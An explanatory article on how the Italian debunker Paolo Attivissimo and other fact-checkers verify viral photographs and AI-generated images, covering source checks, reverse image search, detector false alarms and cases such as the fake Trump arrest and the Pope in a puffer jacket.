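# How Paolo Attivissimo checks AI-generated images and viral fakes

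## Paolo Attivissimo and how he checked photographs before image generators

Paolo Attivissimo is a technology journalist, translator and debunker of hoaxes who works mainly in Italian. He was born in York, England, in 1963 and has lived since 2004 in Lugano, in Italian-speaking Switzerland. Since 2006 he has presented Il Disinformatico, a programme and podcast about computing, online fraud and hoaxes, for RSI, the Italian-language arm of Swiss public broadcasting. He also writes a blog that had the same name for many years. Since 2023 he has also covered synthetic images, which are made by an AI image generator instead of a camera, even when they look like photographs. He had already spent many years checking ordinary photographs, using methods that relied on a faked picture usually having an older original somewhere. That assumption no longer holds for pictures made by image generators.

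### A career in debunking

In the CV on his blog, last updated in February 2024, Attivissimo lists 18 Italian books on information technology, more than 100 articles for Le Scienze (the Italian edition of Scientific American), over 100 million blog views and 410,000 followers on X. He also created the hoax-checking website Servizio Antibufala ("anti-hoax service"), and he advises RSI and the Italian broadcasters RAI and Mediaset on misinformation. Until April 2016 he was president of CICAP Ticino, an association that studies supposedly paranormal phenomena. He also says he helped make a crop circle near Turin in 2014.

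His longest investigations concern the attacks of 11 September 2001 and the Moon landings. He created Undicisettembre, a collaborative blog that examined conspiracy theories about the attacks for Italian-speaking readers. He also wrote a book about the Moon landings, *Luna? Sì, ci siamo andati!* ("The Moon? Yes, we went there!"), and made a free documentary from restored footage of Apollo 11.

Much of Attivissimo's work on the Moon landings already involved photographs. People who believe that NASA staged the landings point to odd reflections in the astronauts' pictures, or to a flag that seems to wave without air, as proof that the pictures were taken in a film studio. *Luna, complottismo e informazione* (Filipelli, 2019), an interview with Attivissimo for a teachers' journal, describes how he takes these oddities one by one and uses documents of the period to put each back in its historical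 context. Sometimes school physics gives a quicker answer. The dust that the astronauts kick up doesn't swirl or hang, because there is no air to hold it, so each grain follows a parabola and drops abruptly. The pictures were genuine despite their apparent oddities, so a strange detail is not enough by itself to show that a photograph is fake.

In 2016 and 2017 Attivissimo advised Laura Boldrini, then president of the Chamber of Deputies, the lower house of Italy's parliament, on fake news. Her initiative, "Basta bufale" ("No more hoaxes"), also involved the debunkers Michelangelo Coltelli and David Puente and the data analyst Walter Quattrociocchi. Attivissimo told Filipelli that the advisers immediately ruled out censorship and government filters. Much of the initiative's output was teaching material, including ten rules for students, produced for the education ministry, and a booklet to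 get children started on checking news. He called this a kind of necessary vaccination.

The radio programme has changed since then. RSI's *Crypto AG, tracciamento Facebook, alligatori nelle fogne* (2020) is a 27-minute episode that covers a Swiss maker of cipher machines, Facebook tracking and alligators in the sewers. The five episodes listed for April and May 2025 in the directory PodcastAI last between 11 and 17 minutes and cover one subject each, and three of them are about AI. Another podcast directory, Rephonic, describes the show as weekly on its *Il Disinformatico* page. In May 2026 the presenters of another RSI programme still introduced him as "our colleague" in RSI's *Quello che non sapevamo sulle AI* (2026). The blog is now called Attivissimo.me. In December 2025 a member of Nexa (2025), a mailing list on internet and society at the Polytechnic of Turin, shared an article from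 it about Meta's income from fraudulent advertisements.

### Tracing a story to its source

On 22 August 2017 Attivissimo spoke to secondary-school students in a theatre in Trento, during an orientation week that the universities of Trento and Bolzano had organised. According to FBK Magazine's *Come difendersi dalle bufale, secondo Paolo Attivissimo* (2017), he mainly criticised copy-and-paste journalism, in which a press agency puts out a false story through haste or incompetence and most of the big newspapers repeat it without checking. Ten newspapers with the same story may therefore amount to one source. The remedy is to trace the story back from the post to the newspaper, then to the agency, and then to whoever first made the claim.

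Attivissimo gave Filipelli two examples of what someone may find on tracing a story back to its source. One man, by then well known to debunkers, sends newsrooms outlandish press releases about celebrities and famous places for his own profit, and journalists in a hurry copy them. The large Italian news agency Adnkronos put out a story about "breatharians", who supposedly live on air alone, and it became the most-clicked article of the day.

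His other warnings at Trento can be turned into questions. One is whether someone earns money from the click, since professional hoaxers live on advertising and write for their audience's prejudices. Another is whether the reader would check harder if the story went against their opinions, since people tend to pick out and share whatever agrees with what they already think, which is known as confirmation bias. He also told the students that anyone with a large following is now, in effect, a newspaper, so a careless share can do more damage than they might suppose.

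Most stories, he said, take five minutes to check, given a little attention and preferably some computer knowledge. This is a rule of thumb rather than a measurement, but an exercise he described to Filipelli gives it some support. He shows students and teachers a photograph attached to a news story and asks them to examine it using logic and what they already know. They gradually conclude that the photograph is out of context, then run a simple image search, which exposes the deception within minutes. The order seems sensible because reasoning produces a specific suspicion, such as the wrong season or the wrong kind of uniform, which the search then tests. But he picks photographs he knows to be false and traceable, so the exercise cannot show how often five minutes would be enough for a picture nobody has checked yet.

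As an experiment, the RSI television programme Patti chiari created a hoax with Attivissimo's advice and showed how it went viral. CORSI, the cooperative society linked to RSI, wrote that the result exposed journalists who did not check their sources and politicians who acted on confirmation bias.

Other organisations have set out much the same approach as a checklist. *Verifica delle informazioni online* (2021), a guide from First Draft, which trained journalists in verification, lists five basic checks that apply equally to an eyewitness video, a doctored photograph or a meme. They begin with whether the account, article or piece of content is the original, who created it, and when. These answers begin to establish a picture's provenance, the record of who made it, when, where and with what, and how it reached the viewer.

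Attivissimo's tools were simple. He complained to Filipelli that people type random words into Google when they could easily restrict a search to specialist sites or newspapers, and he advised teachers to learn from the investigative outlet Bellingcat, as he does himself. According to Bellingcat's *A Beginner's Guide to Social Media Verification*, a check often needs only a critical look at the context and an ordinary search or a reverse image search. Italian journalists were learning the same methods elsewhere. VareseNews' *A #glocal19 si impara a usare Google per smascherare le fake news* (2019) announced a workshop on using Google's image search to test captions and Street View to compare a photograph with its supposed location.

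### What goes into a reverse image search, and what comes back

A reverse image search starts from a picture instead of words. The user uploads a file or pastes in the web address of a picture that is already online, as Navigaweb's *Trovare foto simili e immagini somiglianti cercando da una propria immagine* (2007) explains. The search engine reduces the picture to a compact numerical description of what it looks like, compares this with the descriptions of pictures it has already collected from the web, and lists the matches and the pages they appear on. TinEye mainly looks for copies of the same picture, including copies at other resolutions, while other services also return pictures that merely have similar colours and shapes, which are less useful for checking a photograph. The checker then opens the pages and looks for dates, captions and the photographer's name.

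Social media posts claimed that a black-and-white photograph of a ship packed with people showed Europeans fleeing to North Africa during the Second World War. PolitiFact, an American fact-checking organisation, ran a reverse image search and found a colour version of the same photograph from August 1991. The ship was the Vlora, which brought thousands of Albanians to the Italian port of Bari as communist rule in their country collapsed. The British fact-checking organisation Full Fact also checked the picture, in *Picture of refugees on ship isn’t from WWII* (2021). It searched for the ship's name and found several colour photographs of the same scene. Removing the colour had made the picture look fifty years older but left the outlines unchanged, so a reverse image search could still match them.

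The colour original, together with the ship's identity and the other pictures of the same scene, refutes the caption. The date of the oldest copy online would not have been enough, because a genuine photograph from the 1940s would also have reached the web only in the 1990s or later.

The logic is simpler when a caption ties a photograph to a recent event, because one reliably dated copy from before the event proves the caption false, even if the checker never learns who is in the picture. After the Nepal earthquake of April 2015, a picture of two small children clinging to each other spread on Facebook and Twitter, described as a brother protecting his sister in Nepal, and some people appealed for donations. The BBC's *Haunting 'Nepal quake victims' photo from Vietnam* reports that the photographer, Na Son Nguyen, said he took it in October 2007 in Can Ty, a remote village in northern Vietnam.

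Showing that a photograph was taken somewhere else can disprove its caption, just as showing that it was taken earlier can. Blitz Quotidiano's *Migranti, la foto bufala* dealt with a picture of water crowded with boats, which a caption described as a Libyan port full of migrants ready to sail for Italy. The picture showed the audience at Pink Floyd's 1989 concert in Venice. A viewer who recognises Venice can reject the caption without knowing the year.

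An older copy of a photograph can disprove its caption, but a search that finds no copies doesn't confirm it, because the picture may be new or the search engine may not have indexed it. Web pages can also show the wrong date, so it helps to find a second independent copy or get confirmation from the photographer.

This suited the fakes of the time. Nieman Lab's *Who needs deepfakes?* (2020) reported that most of the visual misinformation people saw was much simpler than deepfakes (video, sound or pictures made or altered with AI to show real people doing or saying things they did not). One common technique was to pass off genuine old photographs and videos as evidence of recent events.

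### The bin Laden montage

One example Attivissimo uses with older students is a fake picture of Osama bin Laden's corpse that ended up on the front pages of many newspapers. Wohlsen (2011), in *Doctored bin Laden corpse photos go viral, global*, reported for the Associated Press that doctored photographs of the body spread through television, print and social media almost as soon as news broke of bin Laden's death on 2 May 2011. iMediaEthics' *Osama bin Laden Fake Corpse Photo Published by UK's Mail, Sun, Mirror* also lists the Telegraph among the British papers that ran one such image and then removed it from their websites.

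A checker could have used the date of the bin Laden photograph to show that it was fake. According to an unsigned blog post, *Web's bin Laden 'death photo' (just the photo) is fake* (2011), a Middle Eastern online newspaper published the picture on 29 April 2009, with a warning that its editor could not tell whether it was genuine. The post is weak evidence by itself, but if the date is right, the picture was published two years before bin Laden died.

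The fake could also be exposed by finding the photographs it was made from. iMediaEthics reproduced a comparison from the Guardian that set the composite beside a real photograph of bin Laden and a picture of an unidentified person. Gizmodo's *This Gross Corpse Is Not Osama bin Laden’s Cadaver* pointed out that the bottom half of the fake was identical to that of the known photograph. The forger had only rescaled it and saved it several times at low quality to make it look like a phone snapshot. When a fake is made from published photographs, searching for a cropped part of it can lead to the originals.

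Wohlsen called the images convincing, while the Gizmodo writer called this one a terrible Photoshop job. Someone judging by eye could have reached either conclusion, but comparing the fake with the original left little to dispute.

The Italian course provider Sapere Digitale (2026) lists four common types of photo manipulation: combining pictures, removing things from them, retouching them and giving them a false context. All four start with a photograph taken by a camera, and a checker has a fair chance of finding that photograph if it is online. If the forger used a private picture, the checker needs other methods, such as FotoForensics, a tool in the same course that analyses the image file for signs of editing.

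### Why a generated picture may have no original

To build an image generator, developers start with an enormous collection of captioned pictures. For a diffusion model, the design behind many generators of the early 2020s, they add random speckle, or "noise", to the pictures and train a neural network to estimate what they added. Each round of training slightly adjusts the network's internal numbers to improve its estimates. The numbers come to encode regularities, such as how light falls on cloth or what sort of shape goes with the word "bishop". The generator uses these regularities to make images, rather than pasting together pieces of stored photographs.

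To make a new picture, the program starts from pure noise and removes a little at a time. At each step, the user's written description steers it towards a picture that fits the words. After a few dozen steps, the image is sharp. Different starting noise gives a different image from the same description.

So an AI-generated image may have no original photograph behind it. An original does exist if the generator has reproduced a training picture almost exactly, which sometimes happens, or if a user gave it a real photograph to alter. Otherwise the oldest copy is the one the maker saved, and a reverse image search has nothing earlier to find. The search also finds nothing earlier for a genuine news photograph that an eyewitness uploaded minutes ago.

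## Checking a picture that may be AI-generated

On 15 March 2023 Midjourney, an AI service that makes pictures from written descriptions, released version 5. Nine days later, in the Il Disinformatico episode *Midjourney 5, le foto sintetiche diventano perfette. Anche per le fake news*, Attivissimo (2023) told listeners that they could no longer trust just any photograph they found online. Anyone could now make thousands of believable fakes of any person or event, quickly and very cheaply.

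In the episode, Attivissimo discusses five ways of checking a picture: reliable sources, reverse image search, visual flaws, detectors and video. He mentions them as they become relevant to his argument, not as steps in a procedure, so the order here is not his. This section starts with the two checks that can sometimes settle a case and ends with Content Credentials, a later aid that he did not discuss.

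### Ask who vouches for the picture

Attivissimo's rule is that nobody should believe a photograph unless a reliable source authenticates it. He said this is a perfect defence in theory. The rule doesn't depend on how the picture looks, so better image generators don't weaken it.

The checker asks whether independent sources confirm the event, and then whether anyone identifiable took the picture or can vouch for it. Attivissimo thought it fairly easy to reject the synthetic pictures of Donald Trump's arrest then circulating, because no news outlet, pro- or anti-Trump, had confirmed an arrest. The lack of coverage was strong evidence in that case, since hundreds of reporters would have covered a real arrest. It is much weaker evidence against a picture of a flooded village or a scuffle in a side street, where there may have been no reporters.

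Sometimes a checker can ask the source directly. According to CEDMO, a central European fact-checking hub, the news agency AFP asked the Vatican's photographic service about a circulating picture of Pope Francis in a puffer jacket, and a spokesman replied that it was fake. EDMO's *Tips for users to detect AI-generated content*, a checklist from the European network of fact-checkers, also begins with sources. It advises readers to look for an existing fact-check, then for confirmation in reliable independent media, and then for warning signs in the account that posted the content, such as an anonymous profile only a few days old.

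Attivissimo added that this approach has a weakness, since reliable sources make mistakes. Newspapers had published the bin Laden corpse picture and a fake photograph of the American politician Sarah Palin because they put getting a scoop ahead of the rule of using only photographs of known provenance. The bin Laden case also shows why a checker needs to verify the picture as well as the event. Bin Laden was dead, as every serious newspaper could confirm, but the photograph was a montage.

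Governments can also be a source of misleading pictures. Longo, in *Remedies to identify videos made by AI*, an article for the Italian business newspaper Il Sole 24 Ore, cites a picture of the civil rights lawyer Nekima Levy Armstrong crying during her arrest in Minnesota. The arrest was real, but the tears were added with AI, and Longo attributes the alteration to the US government. An official account is good evidence of who published a picture, but it doesn't establish that the picture is accurate, and there is more reason for doubt when the publisher gains from it.

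In December 2023, Attivissimo applied the same caution to Google's promotional video for its AI model Gemini. In *Il video dimostrativo di Google Gemini è un falso*, Attivissimo (2023) called the video a fake because Gemini could not do what it showed. He relied on an analysis by Matteo Flora, an Italian commentator on technology, and on statements in Google's own blogs. The most useful source was Google's technical account, which contradicted its advertisement.

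### Search for earlier copies

Attivissimo said that a search by image cannot expose Midjourney's pictures. They usually have no original to find, but the search may still lead to where the maker first posted them, which can be just as useful. Black Dot Research's *Are these photos of Trump being arrested?* describes a reverse image search that led to Eliot Higgins, the founder of Bellingcat, who had written in his post that he was making the pictures. The fact-checking site Snopes traced the Pope picture to a Reddit forum for Midjourney users. Both makers were open about what they were doing, at least where they first posted, but someone who wants to deceive will not disclose it.

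The search is also useful when someone has used AI to alter a real photograph, because the original may be online. Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *WildAIGC-Bench*, collected 600 AI-generated or AI-edited images that had circulated on the web, and linked 20 of the edits to 18 original photographs. In one case, from the Chinese outlet Dazhong News, someone had submitted an edited photograph as evidence of clearing a fire hazard. The original shows two parked vehicles that are missing from the edited version.

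A search that finds no earlier copies can't establish whether a picture is real or AI-generated, since new photographs and new synthetic pictures both have none. At most, it makes it less likely that someone has recycled a well-known old photograph.

Older copies of a picture need more care than they did before 2023. An older copy can still disprove a caption, but it does not show that a camera took the picture, because the copy may be synthetic too.

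### Look for visual flaws

Attivissimo said that before version 5, a person with a little practice could recognise a synthetic picture by flaws such as monstrous hands, mismatched eyes and implausible teeth. He said the new version produced perfect hands and eyes, as well as consistent light and shadow.

That was slightly too strong. The Decoder's *Fake images of Trump's arrest herald the Deepfake era* described the rendering of hands and fingers as significantly improved, but the American journalism institute Poynter (2023) pointed out mangled hands in the Pope picture. Poynter's writer had scrolled past them and believed the picture, so such flaws are not much use if people don't look for them.

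People's accuracy when they are looking for AI-generated images depends heavily on the pictures. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Human Factors in Detecting AI-Generated Portraits*, ran an online experiment between August 2025 and January 2026 with 1,664 people aged 20 to 69. Each participant judged 20 portraits, one at a time, as "real" or "AI". The portraits came from a pool of 70 photographs, 70 images from ChatGPT-4o and 70 from Google's Imagen 3. On average participants got 85.2% right.

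In *We are not able to identify AI-generated images*, Pavão (2025) found that 165 people distinguished AI-generated images from real ones with an average accuracy of only 54%, barely better than chance. They judged 20 images at a time from a set of 120 that Pavão had deliberately made difficult by choosing Midjourney pictures that matched real ones. Participants took 7.3 seconds per image on average, and repeated attempts helped little.

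The lower figure is probably the better guide for a fact-checker, because people tend to share the fakes that look convincing, so a viral picture has already gone through a selection rather like Pavão's. Detection also varies with the subject. In the human tests of *Bridging the Gap Between Ideal and Real-world Evaluation* (2025), participants recognised 58% of the AI-generated images of everyday life but only 40% of those in a group of special scenes. They correctly identified 80% of the real photographs in both groups, so their usual mistake was to accept an AI-generated picture as real. After some training with examples, the proportion of AI images they recognised rose from 42% to 56%, which still left almost half undetected.

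Kim and Kim also asked participants what they had looked for. Among those who used phones, people who mentioned texture scored about four percentage points higher than others, after allowing for age, sex and the other clues they reported. People who mentioned a painting-like appearance or intuition also scored slightly higher, while other common clues made no reliable difference. Participants on computers scored 3.65 points higher than those on phones. They chose their own devices, so the screen may not be the reason, but there is no harm in enlarging a picture on a computer monitor.

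A hand with six fingers is good evidence that something is wrong with a picture. Smaller oddities are weaker evidence, because blur, reflections and heavy compression can make a genuine photograph look strange. Attivissimo knew this from years of arguing about the Moon landings. Finding no flaws is very weak evidence that a picture is genuine.

### Run a detector, and allow for its false alarms

A detector is software that estimates whether AI made a picture. Developers usually train it on large numbers of real and synthetic images to pick up statistical differences between them, often in fine texture that people cannot see. It then scores each new picture and labels those above some threshold as AI-made. Attivissimo named one such service, Hive Moderation, and showed it correctly classifying a synthetic photograph as AI-made. He added that these services are not perfect, and that few people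 know about them and even fewer use them.

The test by Yu and colleagues shows roughly how imperfect detectors are in 2026, although it did not include Hive. It used their 600 circulating fakes and 638 genuine photographs of similar subjects. Ten conventional detectors caught 28% of the fakes on average and wrongly flagged 12% of the photographs. All ten did worse on this test than they had on average across eight earlier test collections, so a detector's advertised accuracy may be a poor guide to how well it works on the pictures that reach a newsroom.

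General-purpose AI models did better. The best of them, Gemini-3.8-Flash, caught 60% of the fakes and wrongly flagged 1.6% of the photographs. Part of this advantage came from information outside the picture. Kimi-K3 correctly rejected a picture of the Hollywood sign on fire, partly because it had information that the sign had survived the wildfire. Some of the fakes were also embedded in social media posts. When Yu and colleagues cropped out the surrounding text, Gemini's catch rate on those images fell from 78% to 60%, and GPT-5.6-sol's fell from 62% to 34%, presumably because a caption or watermark had indicated that the picture was fake. It therefore makes sense to submit both the whole post and the cropped picture, and to read the model's reasons as well as its verdict.

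*Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (2026) reports that the leading models now detect these portraits better than young adults do, but that the confidence they express matches their accuracy less well than people's does.

Compression makes many detectors less accurate because it removes the fine detail they rely on. *Fusion Under Component Failure* (2026) tested a combination of detectors on 2,000 images. The combination misjudged 106, flagging 66 real pictures as AI and missing 40 AI pictures. Those 106 were markedly more compressed than the rest. Social networks and messaging apps compress almost everything, so the checker should look for the largest and earliest copy before running a detector. *Déjà VAE* (2026), which measured false alarms on degraded real photographs, warns that a false accusation can harm a real person.

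Even a much better detector would raise many false alarms if most of the pictures it examined were real. In an invented example, 100 of 1,000 pictures are synthetic, and a detector catches 90% of the synthetic ones and wrongly flags 10% of the real ones. It flags 90 synthetic pictures and 90 of the 900 real ones, so half its alarms are false, although someone might fairly advertise it as 90% accurate.

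If a share *p* of the pictures is synthetic, and the detector flags a share *r* of those and a share *f* of the real ones, the share of flagged pictures that are synthetic is *pr* / (*pr* + (1 − *p*)*f*). The table applies this formula to the same imaginary 1,000 pictures, using the rates that Yu and colleagues measured.

| Detector | Synthetic pictures flagged, of 100 | Real pictures flagged, of 900 | Correct alarms |
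|---|---|---|---|
| Invented example | 90 | 90 | 50% |
| Average of ten conventional detectors, Yu and colleagues | 28 | 104 | 21% |
| Gemini-3.8-Flash, Yu and colleagues | 60 | 14 | 81% |

About four out of five alarms from the average conventional detector would be false. A clean result would also mean little, because 72 of the 868 pictures the detector let through would be synthetic. That is about 8%, compared with 10% before the check.

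If half of the 1,000 pictures were synthetic, the hypothetical detector would flag 450 of them and only 50 real ones, so 90% of the pictures it flagged would be synthetic. This is a good reason to run a detector late, on pictures that other checks have already made suspicious. Using several detectors helps less than one might hope, because they tend to misjudge the same images. In the test by Yu and colleagues, 37% of the AI images were labelled real by at least three quarters of the detectors.

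In October 2023 a free detector called AI or Not labelled a wartime photograph as AI-made, very probably wrongly. The office of Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, had circulated the photograph, saying it showed the burned body of a child. Jackson Hinkle, an American political commentator, ran it through the detector and used the result to cast doubt on the picture. L'Indipendente's *I rivelatori di deepfake rischiano di fare più male che bene* reports that specialists disagreed with the result. Hany Farid, a Berkeley professor who studies synthetic images, said that generators of the time could not produce lines as precise and consistent as those in the photograph.

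Bellingcat had tested AI or Not a month earlier and warned that it often missed compressed AI images, especially photorealistic ones. The dispute over the war photograph concerned the opposite error, since the detector had probably flagged a real picture as AI-generated. Farid's argument is also weaker now, because it relied on what generators could not yet do. Only sources, not Farid or the detector, could establish who the victim was or how they had died.

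### Look for video of the same event

Attivissimo's last remedy in March 2023 was to rely on video, which he said would save us "at least for now". Faking a single photorealistic still was fairly easy by then, but a perfect fake video remained very expensive. He could already see this changing. Runway had just presented Gen-2, which made rather crude clips of up to three seconds from a written description or a photograph, and another program, ModelScope, did the same on a good home computer.

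About two years later, in 2025, Google presented Veo 3. Ricciolini reported in Il Sole 24 Ore that its videos were flooding social media and that deepfakes now fooled even the most attentive observers. OpenAI's Sora 2 followed that autumn. According to The Decoder's *The long predicted deepfake dystopia has arrived with Sora 2*, anyone could use it to turn one line of text into a realistic scene of up to 25 seconds, with sound.

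In *OpenAI's Sora*, Rubinson and Chomnalez (2025) describe testing the video generator for NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sources. They asked Sora for videos supporting 20 false claims and got realistic ones for 16, or 80%. *How Sora's AI videos made going viral easy* (CFJC Today, 2025) reported that by November, AI videos presented as real events were drawing millions of views. OpenAI announced in March 2026 that it was closing Sora, according to AARP's *Why AI slop is dangerous*, but by then there were many other video generators.

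A single clip of unknown origin therefore no longer confirms a doubtful photograph. Several recordings made by unconnected people from different positions still help, because a forger would need to make the people, buildings and weather match in all of them. Attivissimo took much the same view in 2023, saying that video could no longer count as objective proof unless extremely reliable sources, preferably more than one, authenticated it.

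### Content Credentials, and photographs the phone has altered

Content Credentials record a picture's history in its file, whereas detectors try to infer that history from the picture's appearance. As Longo explains, a camera that supports the system records who took the picture, when and with what device, and editing programs add the changes they make, including any use of AI. Some image generators also create a record. The software signs the record cryptographically so that anyone who reads it later can tell if it has been tampered with. Some professional cameras from Sony, Nikon and Leica have the feature built in. The underlying standard, C2PA, is named after the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, whose backers include Adobe, Microsoft, Google and OpenAI.

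The record is easy to lose. A screenshot copies the visible picture into a new file without the old file's history, and converting the file can also remove that history. Social platforms often delete or damage the record when they process an upload. Longo describes a test in which the Washington Post uploaded the same Sora video, with its Content Credentials, to eight platforms. None kept the record intact or displayed it to users. Only YouTube gave any warning, a vague line about altered or synthetic content that viewers had to open the details panel to see.

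A valid record is useful evidence, but a missing one means almost nothing because forgers can make pictures with software that does not write one. Attivissimo raised a similar objection to Midjourney's and TikTok's rules in 2023, saying that anyone with a fairly powerful home computer could avoid them all by installing a generator such as Stable Diffusion.

Google's SynthID instead hides a signal in the image itself. The Gemini app can look for this signal, but this helps only with content from Google's own tools, and Longo notes doubts about how well the signal survives heavy alteration. *La sfida per l’integrità dei contenuti digitali* (2026), from the Trento research centre FBK, still describes provenance standards and cryptography as key tools now that visible clues are fading. For now, these tools are most useful to photographers and newsrooms that want to prove where their own pictures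 came from.

Even a complete record starts only when the camera saves the picture, and the phone may have changed the picture before that. Attivissimo told his listeners that they could not fully trust photographs they had taken themselves. He said Samsung had admitted that some of its phones replaced the Moon in users' photographs with a better image from memory, and that Huawei had done something similar in 2019. Many phones also smooth skin or redirect a person's gaze without the owner realising it. He thought that a camera automatically replacing parts of a picture was a new level of falsification. An honest witness can therefore give a checker an original file containing details that were never in front of the lens.

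## The Trump arrest pictures, the Pope in a puffer jacket and later cases

Attivissimo described these checks on 24 March 2023. His main example was a set of photorealistic pictures of Donald Trump's arrest, which had not happened. Eliot Higgins of Bellingcat had made them with Midjourney 5 four days earlier.

### Donald Trump's arrest

On Saturday 18 March, Trump said he expected the police to arrest him the following Tuesday over hush money he had allegedly paid to an adult film actress. On Monday, Higgins posted his pictures on Twitter. According to ZME Science's *Trump getting arrested and Putin kneeling*, he wrote that he was "Making pictures of Trump getting arrested while waiting for Trump's arrest". *Images Of Trump Arrest Are NOT Real Photos But AI-Generated Images* (Thompson, 2023), from the American fact-checking site Lead Stories, reported that Higgins told a commenter he had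 used Midjourney 5.

In the pictures, as Attivissimo describes them, police officers surround Trump, he struggles with a torn jacket sleeve, he runs with the officers behind him, and he ends up sitting dejectedly in a dirty cell under a cold light. Fortune (2023) noted that Midjourney's new version could mimic the look of news agency photographs. In an email quoted in La Voce di New York's *Il finto arresto di Trump fa il giro del mondo* (2023), Higgins called the pictures political satire and said he had wanted to see whether the program could create realistic scenes. He had expected four or five people to share them. They had nearly 5 million views in two days, according to The Week's *Donald Trump, the Pope and the disruptive power of AI images*.

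Quartz described Higgins's series as clearly marked, while Attivissimo pointed out that the images themselves carried no wording or warning, although Higgins's first tweet said they were generated. Both descriptions are fair, but Attivissimo's point mattered more once people began saving the pictures and reposting them without the explanation. The Quint, an Indian news site, found a post announcing that Trump "has been arrested downtown Washington DC". In the claim that Thompson checked, New York City officers made the arrest. Anyone who saw both versions had a reason to doubt them.

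The decisive evidence for Attivissimo was that no outlet on either side had reported an arrest. Thompson relied on a similar fact, that nobody had indicted or arrested Trump when the pictures appeared. Attivissimo said the lack of news reports was an easy way to tell "for the moment", and that there had been no arrest when he finished the episode. After Trump surrendered to the authorities in Manhattan on 4 April, a search would have found plenty of news of an arrest, and someone seeing Higgins's pictures for the first time would have needed another way to reject them. They could have checked the date, since the pictures were online two weeks before the surrender.

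Anyone who read Higgins's own post knew at once that the pictures were fake, and The Philadelphia Inquirer (2023) reported this on 22 March. Meta labelled them "misleading" on Facebook and Instagram, according to Quartz, but users could still easily find other fake photographs, of Trump in an orange jumpsuit, under the hashtag #trumparrested. Tracing one set of pictures to Higgins did not identify who had made the others.

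The news test also depends on people looking at the news. Attivissimo worried that people who get their information only from social networks or "alternative information" forums might believe the pictures. He thought the pictures could then inflame the American conspiracy movement QAnon and other violent groups. He gave no example of this happening.

### The Pope's puffer jacket

On 25 March, the day after Attivissimo's episode, a picture of Pope Francis in a long white puffer jacket went viral. No analysis of it by Attivissimo has been found, but other fact-checkers and journalists ran several of the checks he recommends.

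Pablo Xavier, a construction worker in Chicago who asked the media not to use his last name, made the picture of the Pope. He told BuzzFeed News that he "just thought it was funny to see the Pope in a funny jacket", according to Smithsonian Magazine's *The Ethics of Creating A.I.-Generated Images of Public Figures*. Popular Science's *Why an AI image of Pope Francis in a fly jacket* reported that he was later among those worried by the reaction. The picture spread from Reddit to Twitter and Facebook, where people mostly shared it as a joke about the Pope's style. Full Fact's *Viral pictures of Pope Francis wearing puffer jacket are AI-generated* found other versions in which he wore sunglasses or large gold and white trainers. Many posts said the pictures were not real photographs, but others did not.

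The clearest evidence was the first post, which Snopes found in Reddit's forum for Midjourney users. It was a gallery of four views of the Pope in the coat. A genuine news photograph would be unlikely to appear there first, in a set of four. Twitter users had also attached a community note, a correction that users write and rate, which pointed to Midjourney.

Edmondo Lilli, a spokesman for the Vatican's photographic service, told AFP on 28 March that the image was fake. By then it had been circulating for three days, and an article Poynter published the same day already treated it as a known fake. Lilli's denial was still useful because it did not depend on trusting an anonymous Reddit post. But a newsroom that waited for it would have responded only after the weekend when most people saw the picture.

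CEDMO reported that Vatican experts also told AFP the coat did not match what popes wear. Attivissimo similarly asks students to compare a doubtful photograph with what they already know before searching. This check works better for someone who knows about papal clothing, and it isn't conclusive, since an admirer could have given the Pope an unusual coat.

My Modern Met's *Photo of Pope Francis Wearing a Stylish Puffer Jacket* called the way the Pope holds a cup one of the biggest, though subtle, clues that the image was AI-generated.

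The picture contradicts Attivissimo's claim, made the day before, that Midjourney 5 produced perfect hands. Malformed hands have also appeared in later images. In October 2026 Pagella Politica's *Un deputato di AVS ha diffuso una foto sulle manifestazioni* (2026) found hands with more than five fingers in a synthetic picture, posted by a member of parliament, of Italian protesters walking arm in arm with police. Attivissimo's warning that people should not rely on their eyes still holds, though. The malformed hand was visible when the science presenter Hank Green asked his followers about the picture, yet nearly half of the 240,000 people who answered had believed it was real.

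### Why more people believed the Pope picture

Poynter and ZME Science both thought that the Trump pictures had fooled fewer people than the Pope picture, but neither had a proper comparison. Green's poll was about the Pope picture, and its respondents were not a random sample. If Poynter and ZME Science are right, it is a little surprising, because Trump had told people to expect his arrest, and they had no such reason to expect the Pope in a puffer jacket.

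Part of the explanation is that a lack of news reports counts heavily against an arrest but hardly at all against a pope going out in a coat. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a viewer starts with even odds that a picture is real, and that no outlet ever reports an invented event. If a real arrest had a 1 in 1,000 chance of going unreported, finding no reports would move the odds to 1,000 to 1 against the picture. If a real outing in a new coat had a 1 in 2 chance of going unreported, finding no reports would move them only to 2 to 1 against. Checking for news reports, Attivissimo's best test for the Trump pictures, would therefore have left the Pope picture looking quite possible.

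Most viewers never tested the picture of the Pope. DesignTAXI's *AI-Generated Pictures Of Pope Francis In Stylish Puffer Jacket Fool The Internet* quotes one who fell for it: "Pope in a winter coat in March? Innocent enough". Being wrong about the coat had few consequences, so viewers had no reason to spend even five minutes checking it. The questions Attivissimo gave the students in Trento would not have helped much. Asking who profits, or whether a story flatters one's own opinions, makes a reader wary of a picture of Trump in handcuffs, but nobody obviously profits from a joke about a coat, and it doesn't favour any side.

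The subject of the pictures may not explain the whole difference. Higgins, a well-known investigator, posted a series of pictures under his own name and said what he was doing, and journalists reported his explanation with the pictures. Xavier had little need to explain his picture because he posted it in a forum where everyone knew the pictures were synthetic, but most people saw it elsewhere. If Higgins had posted a single arrest picture anonymously, more people might have believed it, at least until they saw the television news.

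### Sora's gymnasts

Attivissimo also devoted an episode to OpenAI's video generator Sora and its monstrous gymnasts. OpenAI opened Sora to the public in December 2024, and on 10 December the venture capitalist Deedy Das posted a clip meant to show a gymnast's floor routine. Her arms, legs and torso keep changing places. Neatorama's *Artificial Intelligence Hasn't Quite Mastered Gymnastics* (2024) describes how her head flies off and reattaches itself about nine seconds in. A photographer in the background appears in two places and has four hands.

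The clip needed no fact-checking, because Das said from the start that it was AI video. He called gymnastics "the Turing test" for the technology, after the test of whether a machine can pass for a person. Digital Camera World's *Horrifying yet hilarious viral gymnastics video* reported that the clip had more than 1.7 million views within days, and that OpenAI had admitted at the launch that Sora was weak at complex physical movement. Other users soon got similar results. Al-Sibai, in *OpenAI’s Super-Hyped Sora Goes Absolutely Freakshow*, describes a breakdancer with similarly jumbled limbs, and a gymnast who was meant to flip five times and land in a bucket of mustard. Calmer clips had less obvious errors, such as the word "obey" on a woman's mask coming out as "oeybey".

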